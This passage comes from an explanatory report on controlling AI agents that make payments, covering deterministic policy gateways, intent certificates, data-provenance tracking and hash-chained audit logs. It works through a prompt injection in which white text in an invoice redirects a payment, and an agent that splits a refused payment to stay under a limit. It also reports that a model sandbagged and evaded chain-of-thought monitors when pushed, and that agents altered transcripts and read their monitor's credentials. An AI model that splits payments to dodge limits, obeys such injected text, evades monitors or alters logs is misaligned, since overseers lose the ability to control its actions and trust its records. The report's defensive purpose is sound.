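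*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which an organisation defines a finite list of action types and a deterministic function that allows or denies each request according to its context. If every action has to pass through this function, and the function does not use a language model, nothing the agent's model writes can cause an action that is off the list or denied. This guarantee covers only authorisation, so the model may still attempt any action, or do harm with actions the function allows.

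Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport in a public contest with a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, attackers talked the model into the forbidden behaviour 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded. The comparison is good evidence that persuading a model does not get a request past a rule, although it comes from the system's developer. The contest doesn't show how much legitimate work the stricter policy would block. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always omit this figure, even though a system that refused everything would have a perfect security score.

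Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, gives two examples of languages for writing such rules. One is Cedar, and the other is Rego, the language of the policy software Open Policy Agent. A payments rule in Cedar might look like this:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == Action::"create_payment",
  resource
) when {
  context.supplier_on_file == true &&
  context.amount <= context.effective_limit &&
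  (context.supplier_age_days >= 30 ||
   context.human_approved == true)
};
```

The supplier must be on file, and the amount must be within the agent's effective limit. If the company added the supplier less than 30 days ago, a person must also have approved the payment. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so to add human review, the enforcement point can hold a request that lacks only the approval and evaluate it again once someone approves it.

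The same inputs always give the same verdict, so an investigator can repeat the decision months later. But the verdict is reliable only if the inputs are. If the agent supplies `supplier_on_file` itself, it is effectively authorising its own payment, so the enforcement point should get that value from the supplier register. Uchibeke's sample refund policy has this weakness. It checks that the reason code is on an approved list, but the agent can choose any code from that list.

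Models can still help write the rules. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads the user's task and the tools' documentation, then writes a policy for that task before the agent starts work. The system checks every tool call against this policy. Because the model writes the policy first, instructions in emails and web pages that the agent reads later can't influence it. Surapani and colleagues consider it circular for a model that needs authorisation to write its own policy, because a manipulated prompt could produce broader rules than the user intended. Misleading tool documentation could have the same effect.

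### When the gateway applies an old policy

The 30-day condition is new in version 18 of the payments policy, which takes effect at 14:00. At 14:02, payment agent instance 63 requests a payment of 1,400 euros to supplier-502, which the company added that morning. To save time, the gateway keeps a copy of the policy for five minutes. It fetched its current copy at 13:58, so it applies version 17 and allows the payment without approval.

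```
time            14:02:11
request         pay 1,400.00 EUR to supplier-502
supplier added  today, 09:15
policy          payments policy, version 17
policy hash     b83f...
policy fetched  13:58:20
verdict         allow
```

An investigator can match the hash to version 17 and find that version 18 had replaced it two minutes before the payment. The fetch time shows that the check used a copy cached before the change. Running both versions on the recorded facts confirms that version 17 allows the payment and version 18 holds it for review, so the fault lies with the outdated cache rather than the agent.

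Without the decision record, the investigator would have only the log of the payment and today's policy. If version 18 were still in force, the payment would appear to lack an approval, but the investigator could not tell from the log whether the gateway used an old version, the agent bypassed the gateway, or somebody lost the approval. If the company had since dropped the 30-day condition in version 19, the payment would look normal.

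As with agent types, the hash should come from the rules the gateway has loaded, because somebody could edit the rules without changing the version number.

The company can avoid most such errors by publishing version 18 at 13:50 with a start time of 14:00, so that every gateway has a copy before it takes effect. This does not work for emergency changes, for which the company has to send the new version to the gateways immediately or have them check for a newer version before each payment.

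### aiAuthZ and its test results

Kodathala's aiAuthZ is a gateway that runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. It ties every tool call to a message from a verified user. When Alice writes to the assistant, her software adds a keyed hash that covers her identifier, the session, the message content, a single-use number and the time. By default, the gateway rejects a message if its time is more than 300 seconds off or its number has been used before. Every tool call must refer to the latest verified message, so a document containing the words "Alice has approved this" gives an agent no extra rights.

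The gateway checks that the user's role permits the tool being called, that the arguments (such as file paths, web addresses and recipients) are acceptable, and that the number of calls is within a limit.

In the test of 15 models, the gateway blocked every dangerous call. Kodathala acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners and the test treated the caller as a non-owner. Still, the result shows that the outcome no longer depends on the choice of model.

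A second test shows more about the value of identity. It used nine scenarios based on *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which researchers tried to mislead live agents. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked the arguments but not the user blocked four. In the other five, the attacker wanted a tool that the owner legitimately needed, and a policy that cannot distinguish the two people must either allow or refuse the tool for both. A version with delegation tokens but no rules about arguments blocked none. Kodathala wrote the reduced versions to imitate other designs, so the scores do not measure those designs directly.

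The third test used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The gateway permitted payments only to known payees, and it blocked all seven calls that the two tested models made on an attacker's behalf. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% for both models. No attack had achieved its goal even without the gateway, so on these tasks the company would have disrupted legitimate work for little gain. A rule that held such payments for review, like version 18, might have kept the protection with less disruption.

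In the banking test, the list of known payees provided the protection. Checking the user's identity did not help, because the hidden instructions took effect through the genuine user's session. Kodathala measured decision times of at most 0.03 milliseconds, excluding the network trip to the gateway.

aiAuthZ identifies users more precisely than agents. The software that runs the agents has a service token, but Kodathala does not describe a separate identity for each agent instance.

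### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A policy that checks each request separately can miss the combined effect of several requests. Suppose the payment agent asks to pay a supplier 3,500 euros and the gateway refuses because the limit is 2,000. The agent could then make two payments of 1,750 euros. *Sapien* returns refusals to the agent so that it can correct itself, which spares the user many interruptions. But a model trying to finish its task might correct itself by splitting the payment.

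For payments, a central counter like the one for Alice's daily total can catch this if it also counts by invoice and supplier. Uchibeke's sample passport has a daily cap of 25,000 dollars, but the published algorithm evaluates the rules using only the details of the call and the passport's limits, so some other component would have to supply the amount the agent has already spent.

Limiting what an agent can learn is much harder. Suppose an HR assistant may report average salaries but not individual ones. A department of ten has an average salary of 50,000 euros. After one person leaves, the average for the remaining nine is 49,000. Anyone with both answers can calculate that the person who left earned 500,000 − 441,000 = 59,000 euros, even though the policy permitted each question.

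Database researchers have studied this problem for decades, but Surapani and colleagues warn that the usual remedies, such as adding noise to query answers, do not carry over directly to agents that combine emails, calendars and documents. They assessed ten families of security mechanisms and found that, at best, these partly limit what an agent can learn from permitted sources.

Rules about sequences of actions can reduce the danger. For example, a company could block outside email for the rest of a session once an agent has read salary data. Surapani and colleagues go further, proposing that an agent that has read untrusted content should need fresh authorisation before it writes or sends anything. This would suit an assistant that occasionally reads a web page, but an agent that answers customers' emails all day would need authorisation for almost every reply.

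### Changes between the check and the action

The supplier's bank details could change in the second between the check at 14:02:06 and the payment at 14:02:07. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Human review makes the gap much longer, so if someone approves the payment at 16:30, the gateway should check it again against the current policy, permissions and bank details.

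The request can also change after approval. By default, aiAuthZ returns a decision but does not carry out the call. If the agent's software makes the payment, a hijacked agent could get approval for 1,800 euros and send 18,000. The company can prevent this by turning on aiAuthZ's option to forward approved calls. Alternatively, the gateway could issue a signed permission stating the payee and amount, which the payment service would check against the request it receives.

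Salfeld-Nebgen adds an expiry time to each piece of evidence about the outside world, and recommends a short one, or a fresh check just before the action, for facts that can change abruptly. If the payment service stores the fact itself, it can also detect changes made after the evidence was last checked. For example, it can refuse to pay if the permission specifies version 4 of the supplier's bank details and the service now has version 5.

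Surapani and colleagues suggest testing revocation with a case in which a user grants an agent one hour of database access and revokes it after 45 minutes. The system must refuse a query made at minute 50. A query already running at minute 45 is harder to handle. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that letting someone finish may expose sensitive data, while stopping them at once may severely disrupt their work. The system can stop a long query halfway, but it may be unable to recall a payment that has reached the bank. Payment agents therefore need a final check for revocation immediately before they pay.

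### Governing actions instead of agents

Salfeld-Nebgen argues that the main check on a consequential action should be whether the facts justify it, whoever requests it. Institutions already govern doctors this way. Before a doctor can prescribe a controlled drug, they require a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, but they do not monitor the doctor's reasoning.

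The forged invoice from Alice's approved pile is strong evidence for this view, because better proof of the agent's identity would have made no difference. Requiring confirmation from the warehouse that the goods had arrived, and from the real supplier that the bank account was theirs, would have stopped the payment. A policy based only on the tool and its arguments cannot take these facts into account, because they are in other systems.

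In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent declares what it intends to do, and a central hub replies with a random identifier for that intention and a list of the required evidence. The agent collects the evidence from independent sources, each of which checks one fact and signs a statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time. The agent delivers these statements to the hub, which verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, evaluates a Cedar policy, and then carries out the action or issues a narrow permission for it. The agent cannot forge the evidence because it does not have the sources' keys.

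The sample policy for releasing software requires passing tests, test coverage of at least 80% of the code, two approvals, and no remaining serious vulnerabilities. It places no condition on who makes the request. For a supplier payment, the evidence could be a matching order, a confirmed delivery, a verified bank account, and proof that the invoice has not already been paid. Each statement should specify what it applies to. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the statement that the tests passed omits the software version, so the testing service would have to work out the version from the identifier.

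When the facts fully justify an action, the policy decision can rely on those facts instead of the agent's identity. An attacker who takes over the payment agent could then do little more than pay a genuine bill to the genuine supplier.

Identity is still necessary when a rule concerns a person. Whether Bob may read a colleague's salary depends on Bob's job, not on the salary file. Even the prescribing example requires a valid licence, so the licensing authority has to know whose licence to check. The two approvals for a software release are also of little use unless they come from different people.

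Evidence about an action doesn't show which agent took it or for whom. If an agent submits a hundred unjustified payment requests, the hub can refuse them all, but the company still needs to know which instance to stop and who started it. Salfeld-Nebgen's log entries contain the identifier of the intention, the type of action, a signed receipt and a link to earlier entries, but none of these directly identifies the agent or the person it acted for.

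Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. A signature proves that the warehouse confirmed the delivery, not that the goods arrived. An agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of justified steps. Collecting evidence also takes time and engineering effort, so the design covers only the actions an organisation designates as high-risk. The design is so far a proof of concept.

A company can use both approaches in one policy. For payments above 1,000 euros, the rule could require both an effective limit that covers the amount and signed evidence of the delivery and the bank account. If the evidence is genuine but Alice's limit is too low, the payment waits for someone with a higher limit.

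## What can be known about an agent's purpose

A payment can pass every check on identity, permissions and policy and still serve a purpose that nobody at the company intended. Suppose payment agent instance 17 pays 1,800 euros to a supplier on file. It may have paid to settle an approved invoice, to clear a disputed invoice from its queue so that it could report the job as finished, or because a document contained a hidden instruction. The decision record could show the same agent, delegation chain, permissions, policy version and stated task in all three cases.

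### Task, stated reason and cause

People use "purpose" to mean three things. The task is what the user asked for, such as "settle the approved supplier invoices". The stated reason is the agent's account of why it is taking an action. The cause is whatever in the model and its input produced the action.

A company can record only the task before the agent starts work. Alice's message, which sets the task, arrives through a channel that the company can authenticate, and the company can store it without understanding the model. The agent writes its stated reason during the run, so that reason is an output of the system the company is trying to check. The cause of the agent's action is a computation that doesn't exist until the model runs, often on a vendor's servers.

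Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, distinguish the user's request as expressed, the software's interpretation of it, and the part of that interpretation that existing permissions allow. None of these proves what the user had in mind. If Alice is colluding with a supplier, the company will have an accurate record of the task she set but no sign of why she set it.

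### Turning a task into limits on actions

Storing the task as a sentence does not stop an agent from doing something else. Zhu and Wang convert it into an intent certificate, a short-lived record on the server of what a particular request justifies. For Alice's request, it might contain:

```
request hash   c82e...
issued for     Alice, session 551, message 3
may do         read invoices, create payments
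may not do     export, delete, change supplier details
resources      approved invoices, suppliers on file
limit          2,000 EUR per payment
confidence     0.91
expires        14:30
```

The certificate works through a gateway between the agent and its tools:

1. The gateway takes the request only from Alice's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages, tool results, the agent's memory and the assistant's earlier replies can inform the agent's plan, but they cannot authorise anything.
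2. A classifier, which can be a set of rules or a language model, proposes the kinds of action, the limits and a confidence score. The gateway checks the proposal against fixed constraints and issues the certificate.
3. The gateway takes the list of tools that existing permissions allow and removes those the task does not need. The model then chooses from the shorter list.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway checks the ordinary permissions. It then checks that the certificate is valid and belongs to this user, that it covers this kind of action, and that the payee, the amount and the estimated effect are within its limits.
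5. The gateway refuses the call, asks Alice to clarify, saves a draft, calculates the effect without carrying it out, asks for confirmation, or executes the call.
6. It records the decision with the certificate's identifier. The certificate can expire at a set time, after a number of turns in the conversation, or once the action is complete.

A certificate can only remove permissions, so if an attacker fools the classifier, the agent may keep permissions the task doesn't need, but it cannot gain any the company withheld. Limiting the agent to what Alice asked for is harder, because it requires an accurate certificate and a sound estimate of what each tool will do.

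### How the certificates performed

Zhu and Wang built a prototype on OpenPort, a gateway design they helped develop. They first tested it with certificates they wrote themselves on 176 invented tasks, 74 of which were attacks or ambiguous requests. Without certificates, the gateway exposed an unnecessary high-risk tool or accepted an unsuitable action in all 74. With them, it did so in none, so the enforcement works when the certificate is right.

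In a second test, three language models wrote the certificates and planned the actions. Each model attempted 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the gateway carried out no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts. A draft changes nothing by itself, but a busy reviewer might approve it.

It is unclear how much the certificates contributed to the count of zero unsafe actions. OpenPort saves many writes as drafts with or without certificates, and it also carried out no unsafe actions without them in the 176-task test. Zhu and Wang didn't run the three models without certificates.

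The drawback is clearer, since none of the 108 trials with legitimate tasks ended with the task completed without review. In 36 the gateway produced a draft for someone to approve, and in 67 the agent's call was malformed. A company could not use this prototype to pay invoices without involving a person in every payment.

Of the 40 unsafe drafts, 24 followed an inflated amount that the certificate did not rule out because its limits were missing or weak. In the other 16, a misleading tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. In a separate test of 55 requests, the models identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right resources only 18% to 58%.

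Zhu and Wang calculated that a stricter check on the limits would have rejected all 40. It would also have reduced the legitimate drafts from 36 to 15. They devised the check after examining these same failures, so it might do worse on new ones.

### Checking what the agent says about its action

An agent's stated reason for an action is easy to collect, but it may not be what caused the action. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, cite research in which models' written reasoning left out features of the input that had influenced their answers. Their design therefore has the agent fill in a form with specific claims about the action, and a gateway compares each claim with facts it holds independently, without judging whether the reason is sincere.

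| The agent's claim | What the gateway compares it with | Result of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action and tool | The intent certificate, the tool registry and the call itself | Deny |
| Payee and amount | The call and the certificate's limits | Deny |
| Untrusted content in use | The gateway's own record of the agent's context | Deny if the agent left it out |
| Risk level | The company's rating of the tool | Review if the agent understated it |
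| Uncertainty | Nothing | Review if high, no effect if low |
| Reason in free text | Nothing | No effect |

For amounts, the rule is that the call must not exceed the claim, and the claim must not exceed the certificate:

```
amount in the call  <=  amount claimed  <=  certificate limit
      1,800         <=       1,800      <=       2,000
```

If the agent claims 1,500 euros but tries to pay 1,800, the gateway refuses the payment. If a fact is missing on the company's side, the gateway sends the call for review instead of relying on the agent's claim. A high-risk tool requires review even when every claim matches.

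Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 136 scenarios that they wrote themselves. The full check refused all 96 calls with serious contradictions and sent all 32 doubtful ones to review. This mainly shows that the software follows its rules, since the same rules defined the right answers. The results from weaker versions are more informative. A gateway that accepted any written justification, but sent calls to high-risk tools to review, allowed 60 of the 96. One that checked the agent's claims only against the call itself allowed 35, partly because an agent can accurately describe an unauthorised call.

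They also asked four language models to fill in the form. On the first attempt, 71 of 96 forms led to the expected decision. Two models succeeded every time, while a small one failed 17 of 24 times, often because the software could not read its output. Feedback didn't help overall, since 3 forms improved and 8 got worse. The gateway allowed none of the 64 attempts it should have refused, although it sent some to review instead.

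The last test adapted 12 attacks on banking tasks from AgentDojo. Payments were high-risk, so all 12 would have gone to review. The full check refused them instead, which removed 12 chances for a reviewer to make a mistake but blocked nothing that would otherwise have run without review. Every claim in this test accurately described the proposed call. The gateway detected the attacks because the calls did not match the user's task, not because of anything in the agent's explanation.

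### What happens when the task is vague

If Alice writes only "sort out my invoices", she could want the agent to pay them, file them, dispute the wrong ones or delete duplicates. An intent certificate can classify such a request as "unknown", which limits the agent to minimal tools or drafts until Alice clarifies. In one trial with an ambiguous request, a model gave its interpretation a confidence of 0.2 and the system took no action.

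A confident guess is more dangerous, because if the classifier treats "sort out" as covering reading, paying, editing and deleting, almost anything the agent does to an invoice will fit the certificate. In the 176-task test, hand-written certificates led to a request for clarification in 14 of the 102 legitimate tasks, while certificates from simple rules did so in only 2. The rules produced more usable drafts, but Zhu and Wang warn that this may be because the rules were less cautious.

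Checking the agent's claims does not solve the problem, because the company has no precise limits to compare them with. If the certificate sets no limit on the amount, the payment goes to review, and the reviewer has to guess what Alice meant. The tests with language models do not show how often this would happen, because Zhu and Wang supplied complete facts for every task.

Splitting the work between two certificates is better. The first could let the agent read the invoices and show Alice a list. After she selects three to pay, the second could specify those three invoices, with their payees and amounts. This requires one more exchange with Alice, but it gives anyone else much less opportunity to influence the payments.

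### Instructions hidden in an invoice

In prompt injection, an agent treats text it reads as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues regard this as a way to bypass authorisation as well as a weakness of language models. The text has no authority, but the agent acts on it with the user's authority, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

Suppose Alice has asked the assistant to settle all approved invoices, and her certificate covers any supplier on file. Invoice 8841 is a genuine bill for 1,800 euros from supplier-311. Somebody has added a sentence to the PDF in white text, saying that supplier-640 now collects this debt. Supplier-640 is on file because it once did a small job for the company. Payment agent 17 reads the sentence and pays supplier-640.

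As with the forged invoice in Alice's approved pile, every field of the decision record is accurate, including the agent and the user, but Alice never asked for a payment to supplier-640. An investigator who assumed that choice came from the delegation chain would blame the wrong person. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that intent certificates cannot stop an attack that changes details within what the certificate permits. They recommend also tracking where inputs come from.

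A record that lists only the documents the agent used would not reveal the problem, because an honest payment of this invoice also depends on invoice 8841. The company needs the origin of each value:

| Value in the payment | Origin in an honest payment | Origin in the altered payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, 1,800 euros | Invoice 8841 | Invoice 8841 |
| Payee | Supplier-311, from the purchase order | Supplier-640, from text in invoice 8841 |

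The company could require the payee to come from the purchase order but let the amount come from the invoice if it matches the order. The gateway would then hold the altered payment. Banning all values from untrusted documents would be simpler, but it would stop every payment whose amount came from an invoice.

The hidden sentence might instead give only the supplier's name, so that the agent looks up the number in the supplier register. The number then comes from a trusted source, but the hidden sentence determined which supplier the agent looked up. To catch this, the tracking software has to treat a lookup result as untrusted if the search term was untrusted.

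Other influences are harder to trace, partly because models rephrase what they read. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that text can also affect which action the agent chooses without appearing in the action, or remain in memory and take effect in a later session. The paper introduces NeuroTaint, which reconstructs such connections after a run. This could help someone investigate the payment to supplier-640, but would come too late to prevent it.

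### PACE and its measured cost

Some systems track the origins of information while the agent is working. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, which separates the control of the agent's actions from the data it reads, and Fides, which labels information by confidentiality and trustworthiness. A newer system, PACE, is designed to check every tool call immediately before it runs (Li, Wang and colleagues, *PACE*, 2026).

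PACE first freezes the call so that its arguments cannot change during the check. It compares each argument with values from earlier in the run, whose origins it has stored. It treats anything from a web page, tool result, document or memory entry as untrusted, along with any value derived from untrusted inputs. From this, it builds a graph of how data could have reached the proposed action. If the action is unsafe and a path leads to it from an untrusted source, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut the path, which often means blocking the call.

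A separate check compares the call's effects with what the user's authenticated request allows. Text from the model cannot extend that authority.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight security benchmarks with three families of models. PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. Its success rate on ordinary tasks was at most three percentage points below that of an agent without defences. In a smaller test, attackers who adapted to the defence failed in all 30 attempts to exceed the user's authority. This is a small sample, and if each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, all 30 would still fail about 6% of the time.

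These figures come from a version of PACE that can restore a call the origin check blocked if the effect check approved it. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a strict version, which keeps every cut and rechecks the final call. Alice's request covers payments to any supplier on file, so in the tested version the effect check might approve the payment to supplier-640 and override the warning about its origin. The strict version would avoid this, but Li and colleagues did not measure how much legitimate work it would block.

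In their analysis of 1,167 paired cases, most of the security gain also came from the effect check. The results are therefore better evidence for comparing actions with the user's request than for tracking origins. A company worried about altered invoices should test that case separately.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If payment agent 17 wrote "the invoice says to pay supplier-640 instead", a monitor could flag the payment before the agent made it. OpenAI's estimate that it could have detected the July intrusion earlier is based partly on this kind of monitoring.

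Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this form of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

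The decline extended beyond one narrow test. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can, but not how often it would do so without being told to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended on written reasoning, Astra could have received fewer partly because its reasoning revealed less.

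The trend may continue for technical reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

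People can disagree about why an agent acted even when they can read its reasoning, as they did after the Hugging Face intrusion. An incriminating sentence in the reasoning is a good reason to stop a payment, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Evidence from inside the model

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. One possibility is interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a model. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect signs of a concept in the model's internal activity. They can also alter that activity and see whether the output changes. Altering the activity gives stronger evidence, because a probe may only detect something that happens to accompany the behaviour.

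For the altered invoice, a researcher might suppress the internal activity associated with the hidden sentence. If the agent then chose supplier-311, that would be good evidence that the sentence had caused the choice of supplier-640. Most companies cannot do this, because their models run on a vendor's servers, but they can run a simpler experiment and give the agent the same task without the sentence. Model outputs vary from run to run, so one repetition is not enough. If the agent paid supplier-640 in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and in none of 20 without it, the sentence would almost certainly be responsible. AttriGuard, a defence that Zhu and Wang compare with their own, is also designed to determine whether the user's request or untrusted content caused an action.

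Neither kind of experiment can certify that an agent has no purpose other than its task, because each covers only particular runs of a particular model, and certification would also have to cover untried inputs. Interpretability methods usually explain only part of a model's computation, so the unexplained part may contain another influence. A probe that works on known attacks may miss a new one. Researchers also have no agreed way to decide which pattern of internal activity would count as an intention to pay the wrong supplier.

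When hijackings are rare, even an accurate monitor can flag mostly legitimate payments. Suppose a probe or reasoning monitor flags 95% of payments by hijacked agents and 1% of legitimate ones, and that hijacked agents make 100 of every million payments. The monitor will flag 95 of those 100, along with 9,999 legitimate payments. Fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct, and five bad payments will go through without a flag. A company can reasonably hold a flagged payment until someone has compared it with the purchase order. It should record the flag as the output of a particular version of a monitor, not as a finding about why the agent acted.

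## Keeping records that cannot be quietly changed

An investigator can rely on a decision record only if nobody has changed it since the enforcement point wrote it. Someone who hijacks an agent may try to erase the evidence, an employee may try to shift the blame to another team's agent, and the company may want to alter damaging records before a lawsuit. Cryptography can expose changes by any of them, but only with help from a party that none of them controls.

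### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

If an agent writes its own log, anyone who controls the agent can also control what the log contains. After the July 2026 intrusion, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and that all the alterations it saw were small. OpenAI said that the attempts to alter records it observed had not affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

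The enforcement point is well placed to write the record because it already receives every request. It should store the record on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, using an account that can add entries but not edit or delete them. Then even an intruder who takes over the enforcement point cannot change existing entries. The people who administer the log should not be the people who run the agents.

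The logging system's credentials need the same protection. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. Such a credential does less damage if it only permits adding log entries.

Some information in a record, such as the stated reason for a payment, still has to come from the agent, and the record should label it as the agent's claim. The enforcement point can record the request it received from the agent and the result the payment service sent back, so it doesn't need the agent's version of either.

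### A hash chain with four entries

A hash chain makes later changes visible by including the hash of each entry in the next one. In aiAuthZ, Kodathala calculates an entry's hash from the previous entry's hash, the entry's sequence number and its main fields in a fixed format. A chain of four entries from Alice's company might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
no.  previous  entry                                             hash
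1    0000      90416: instance 18, 640 EUR to supplier-207, allow    3fa1
2    3fa1      90417: instance 17, 1,800 EUR to supplier-311, allow  8c0e
3    8c0e      90417: outcome, paid                                  d27b
4    d27b      90418: instance 63, 1,400 EUR to supplier-502, allow  61f4
```

Suppose the employee responsible for instance 17 edits entry 2 so that it names instance 18. To verify the chain, a program starts at entry 1, recalculates every hash and compares it with the stored one. This will reveal the edit unless the employee also replaced the stored hashes for entry 2 and every later entry.

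| What the employee changes | Where verification fails |
|---|---|
| Only the text of entry 2 | At entry 2, because the text now produces the hash b95d but the stored hash is 8c0e |
| The text of entry 2 and its stored hash | At entry 3, which still gives 8c0e as the previous hash |
| Entry 2 and every hash from there to the end | Nowhere, but the chain now ends in e38a instead of 61f4 |

Kodathala's checking program reports the first break and distinguishes a wrong hash from a wrong link to the previous entry. It also reports gaps in the sequence numbers, which appear if somebody deletes an entry from the middle.

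The last entry in a hash-chained log is easier to change than the others because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final event. It exposed no forks, in which someone shows different people different continuations of the same log. Each version is a valid chain, so nobody can detect the fork from one version alone.

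### When someone rewrites the whole chain

Anyone can calculate a hash, so an employee who can write to the whole log can rebuild the chain from entry 2 onwards. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event, and at that speed rebuilding a million entries would take about 48 seconds. Signing the entries stops people who lack the signing key, but not an intruder who has stolen it or a company that wants to rewrite its own log.

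The rebuilt chain ends in e38a, while the original ended in 61f4. To expose the change, someone must have received the original final hash and kept it where the employee could not alter it. This outside copy is called an anchor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that a log kept within the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but everyone else must still trust the operator.

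According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, storage that permits writing but not overwriting is enough for checks inside a company if a different team controls it. Two companies that expect disputes can agree in advance on a timestamping authority, which signs each hash it receives along with the time of receipt. They could also use a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but no changes. Browsers and website owners already rely on such logs to expose falsely issued web certificates.

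Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, which they consider worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. They measured the computing needed on a test network and estimated the fees. Publishing one hash for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They did not test timestamping or transparency logs for comparison. Alice's company probably doesn't need a blockchain, since it could send its latest hash to its external auditor.

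How often the company sends the auditor a hash of its log limits how far back an intruder can rewrite entries undetected. If it sends one hourly, on the hour, an intruder who takes over the log at 14:50 can rewrite the record of the 14:02 payment without contradicting the auditor's copy. At one event per second, sending a hash every 100 events reduces this window to 100 seconds. An operator could also hold back a hash to gain time to edit the log, so the auditor should raise an alarm when one is late. Entries that an intruder writes after taking over remain unreliable however often the company sends hashes.

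If the auditor's hash doesn't match, the company knows that somebody changed the log. But nobody can recover the original entries from a hash, so the company also needs a copy of them in a separate place.

### Proving one entry without showing the others

Suppose a supplier disputes Alice's payment and wants proof that the company authorised it before paying. With a hash chain, the supplier would need entry 2 and every later entry to recalculate the final hash. In a log of a million entries, the company might have to reveal almost a million records about other people's payments.

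A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining the hashes in pairs:

```
                  root
            /              \
         h12                h34
        /    \             /    \
      h1      h2         h3      h4
      |       |          |       |
  entry 1  entry 2   entry 3  entry 4
```

The company hashes each of the four entries to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. It hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, which it sends to the auditor. To prove to the supplier that entry 2 is in the log without sending the other entries, the company gives it entry 2, h1 and h34. The supplier calculates h2 from the entry, h12 from h1 and h2, and the root from h12 and h34, then asks the auditor whether this root matches the one the company sent.

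With four entries, the proof takes two hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more:

```
       4 entries = 2^2     2 hashes
   1,024 entries = 2^10   10 hashes
1,048,576 entries = 2^20  20 hashes
```

Proving that a log of about a million entries contains a particular entry takes 20 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof fits in 640 bytes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues build a new tree for each batch of 100 events and hash its root together with the previous batch's result. If someone removes a whole batch, the next result no longer matches. In their test, the trees exposed the changes to the final event that the chain had missed, and comparison with the published hashes exposed the forks. They simulated the tampering and ran each case once, so the perfect scores show that the design works as intended, but not how it would perform against a real intruder.

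### What a verified log does not prove

A log that matches its outside anchor contains the same entries, in the same order, as when the company sent the hash. Those entries can still be wrong: if someone used Alice's stolen credential, the record would name Alice, and the chain would preserve that mistake.

In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, outsiders can use the log to repeat much of the original check, but a compromised source or leaked signing key would undermine every condition that relies on it.

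It also matters who could have produced a signature. aiAuthZ ties Alice's messages to her with a keyed hash, which uses a secret key that she and the gateway share. Her company can be confident that a message came from her, but a court that distrusts the company cannot, because the company could have used the key to make the message itself. Kodathala suggests public-key signatures for such cases. Only Alice would hold the private key, but the company would have to help every user manage one.

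A verified log may still be missing actions. If an agent bypasses the enforcement point, its payment never gets a sequence number, so the log's numbering shows no gap. Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and outside anchors cannot detect such an omission, because it changes none of the entries they protect. Zhao also cites a preprint that planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, because the harness had calculated valid hashes for the falsified log. A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

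Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim to guarantee complete records. They suggest that hardware attestation could later prove that the gateway runs an unmodified program, which would make it harder for an operator to disable the recording. A buyer whose vendor promises "tamper-proof logs" should ask, as Zhao recommends, which record the agent does not write, such as the bank's list of payments.

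### Joining the records of several services

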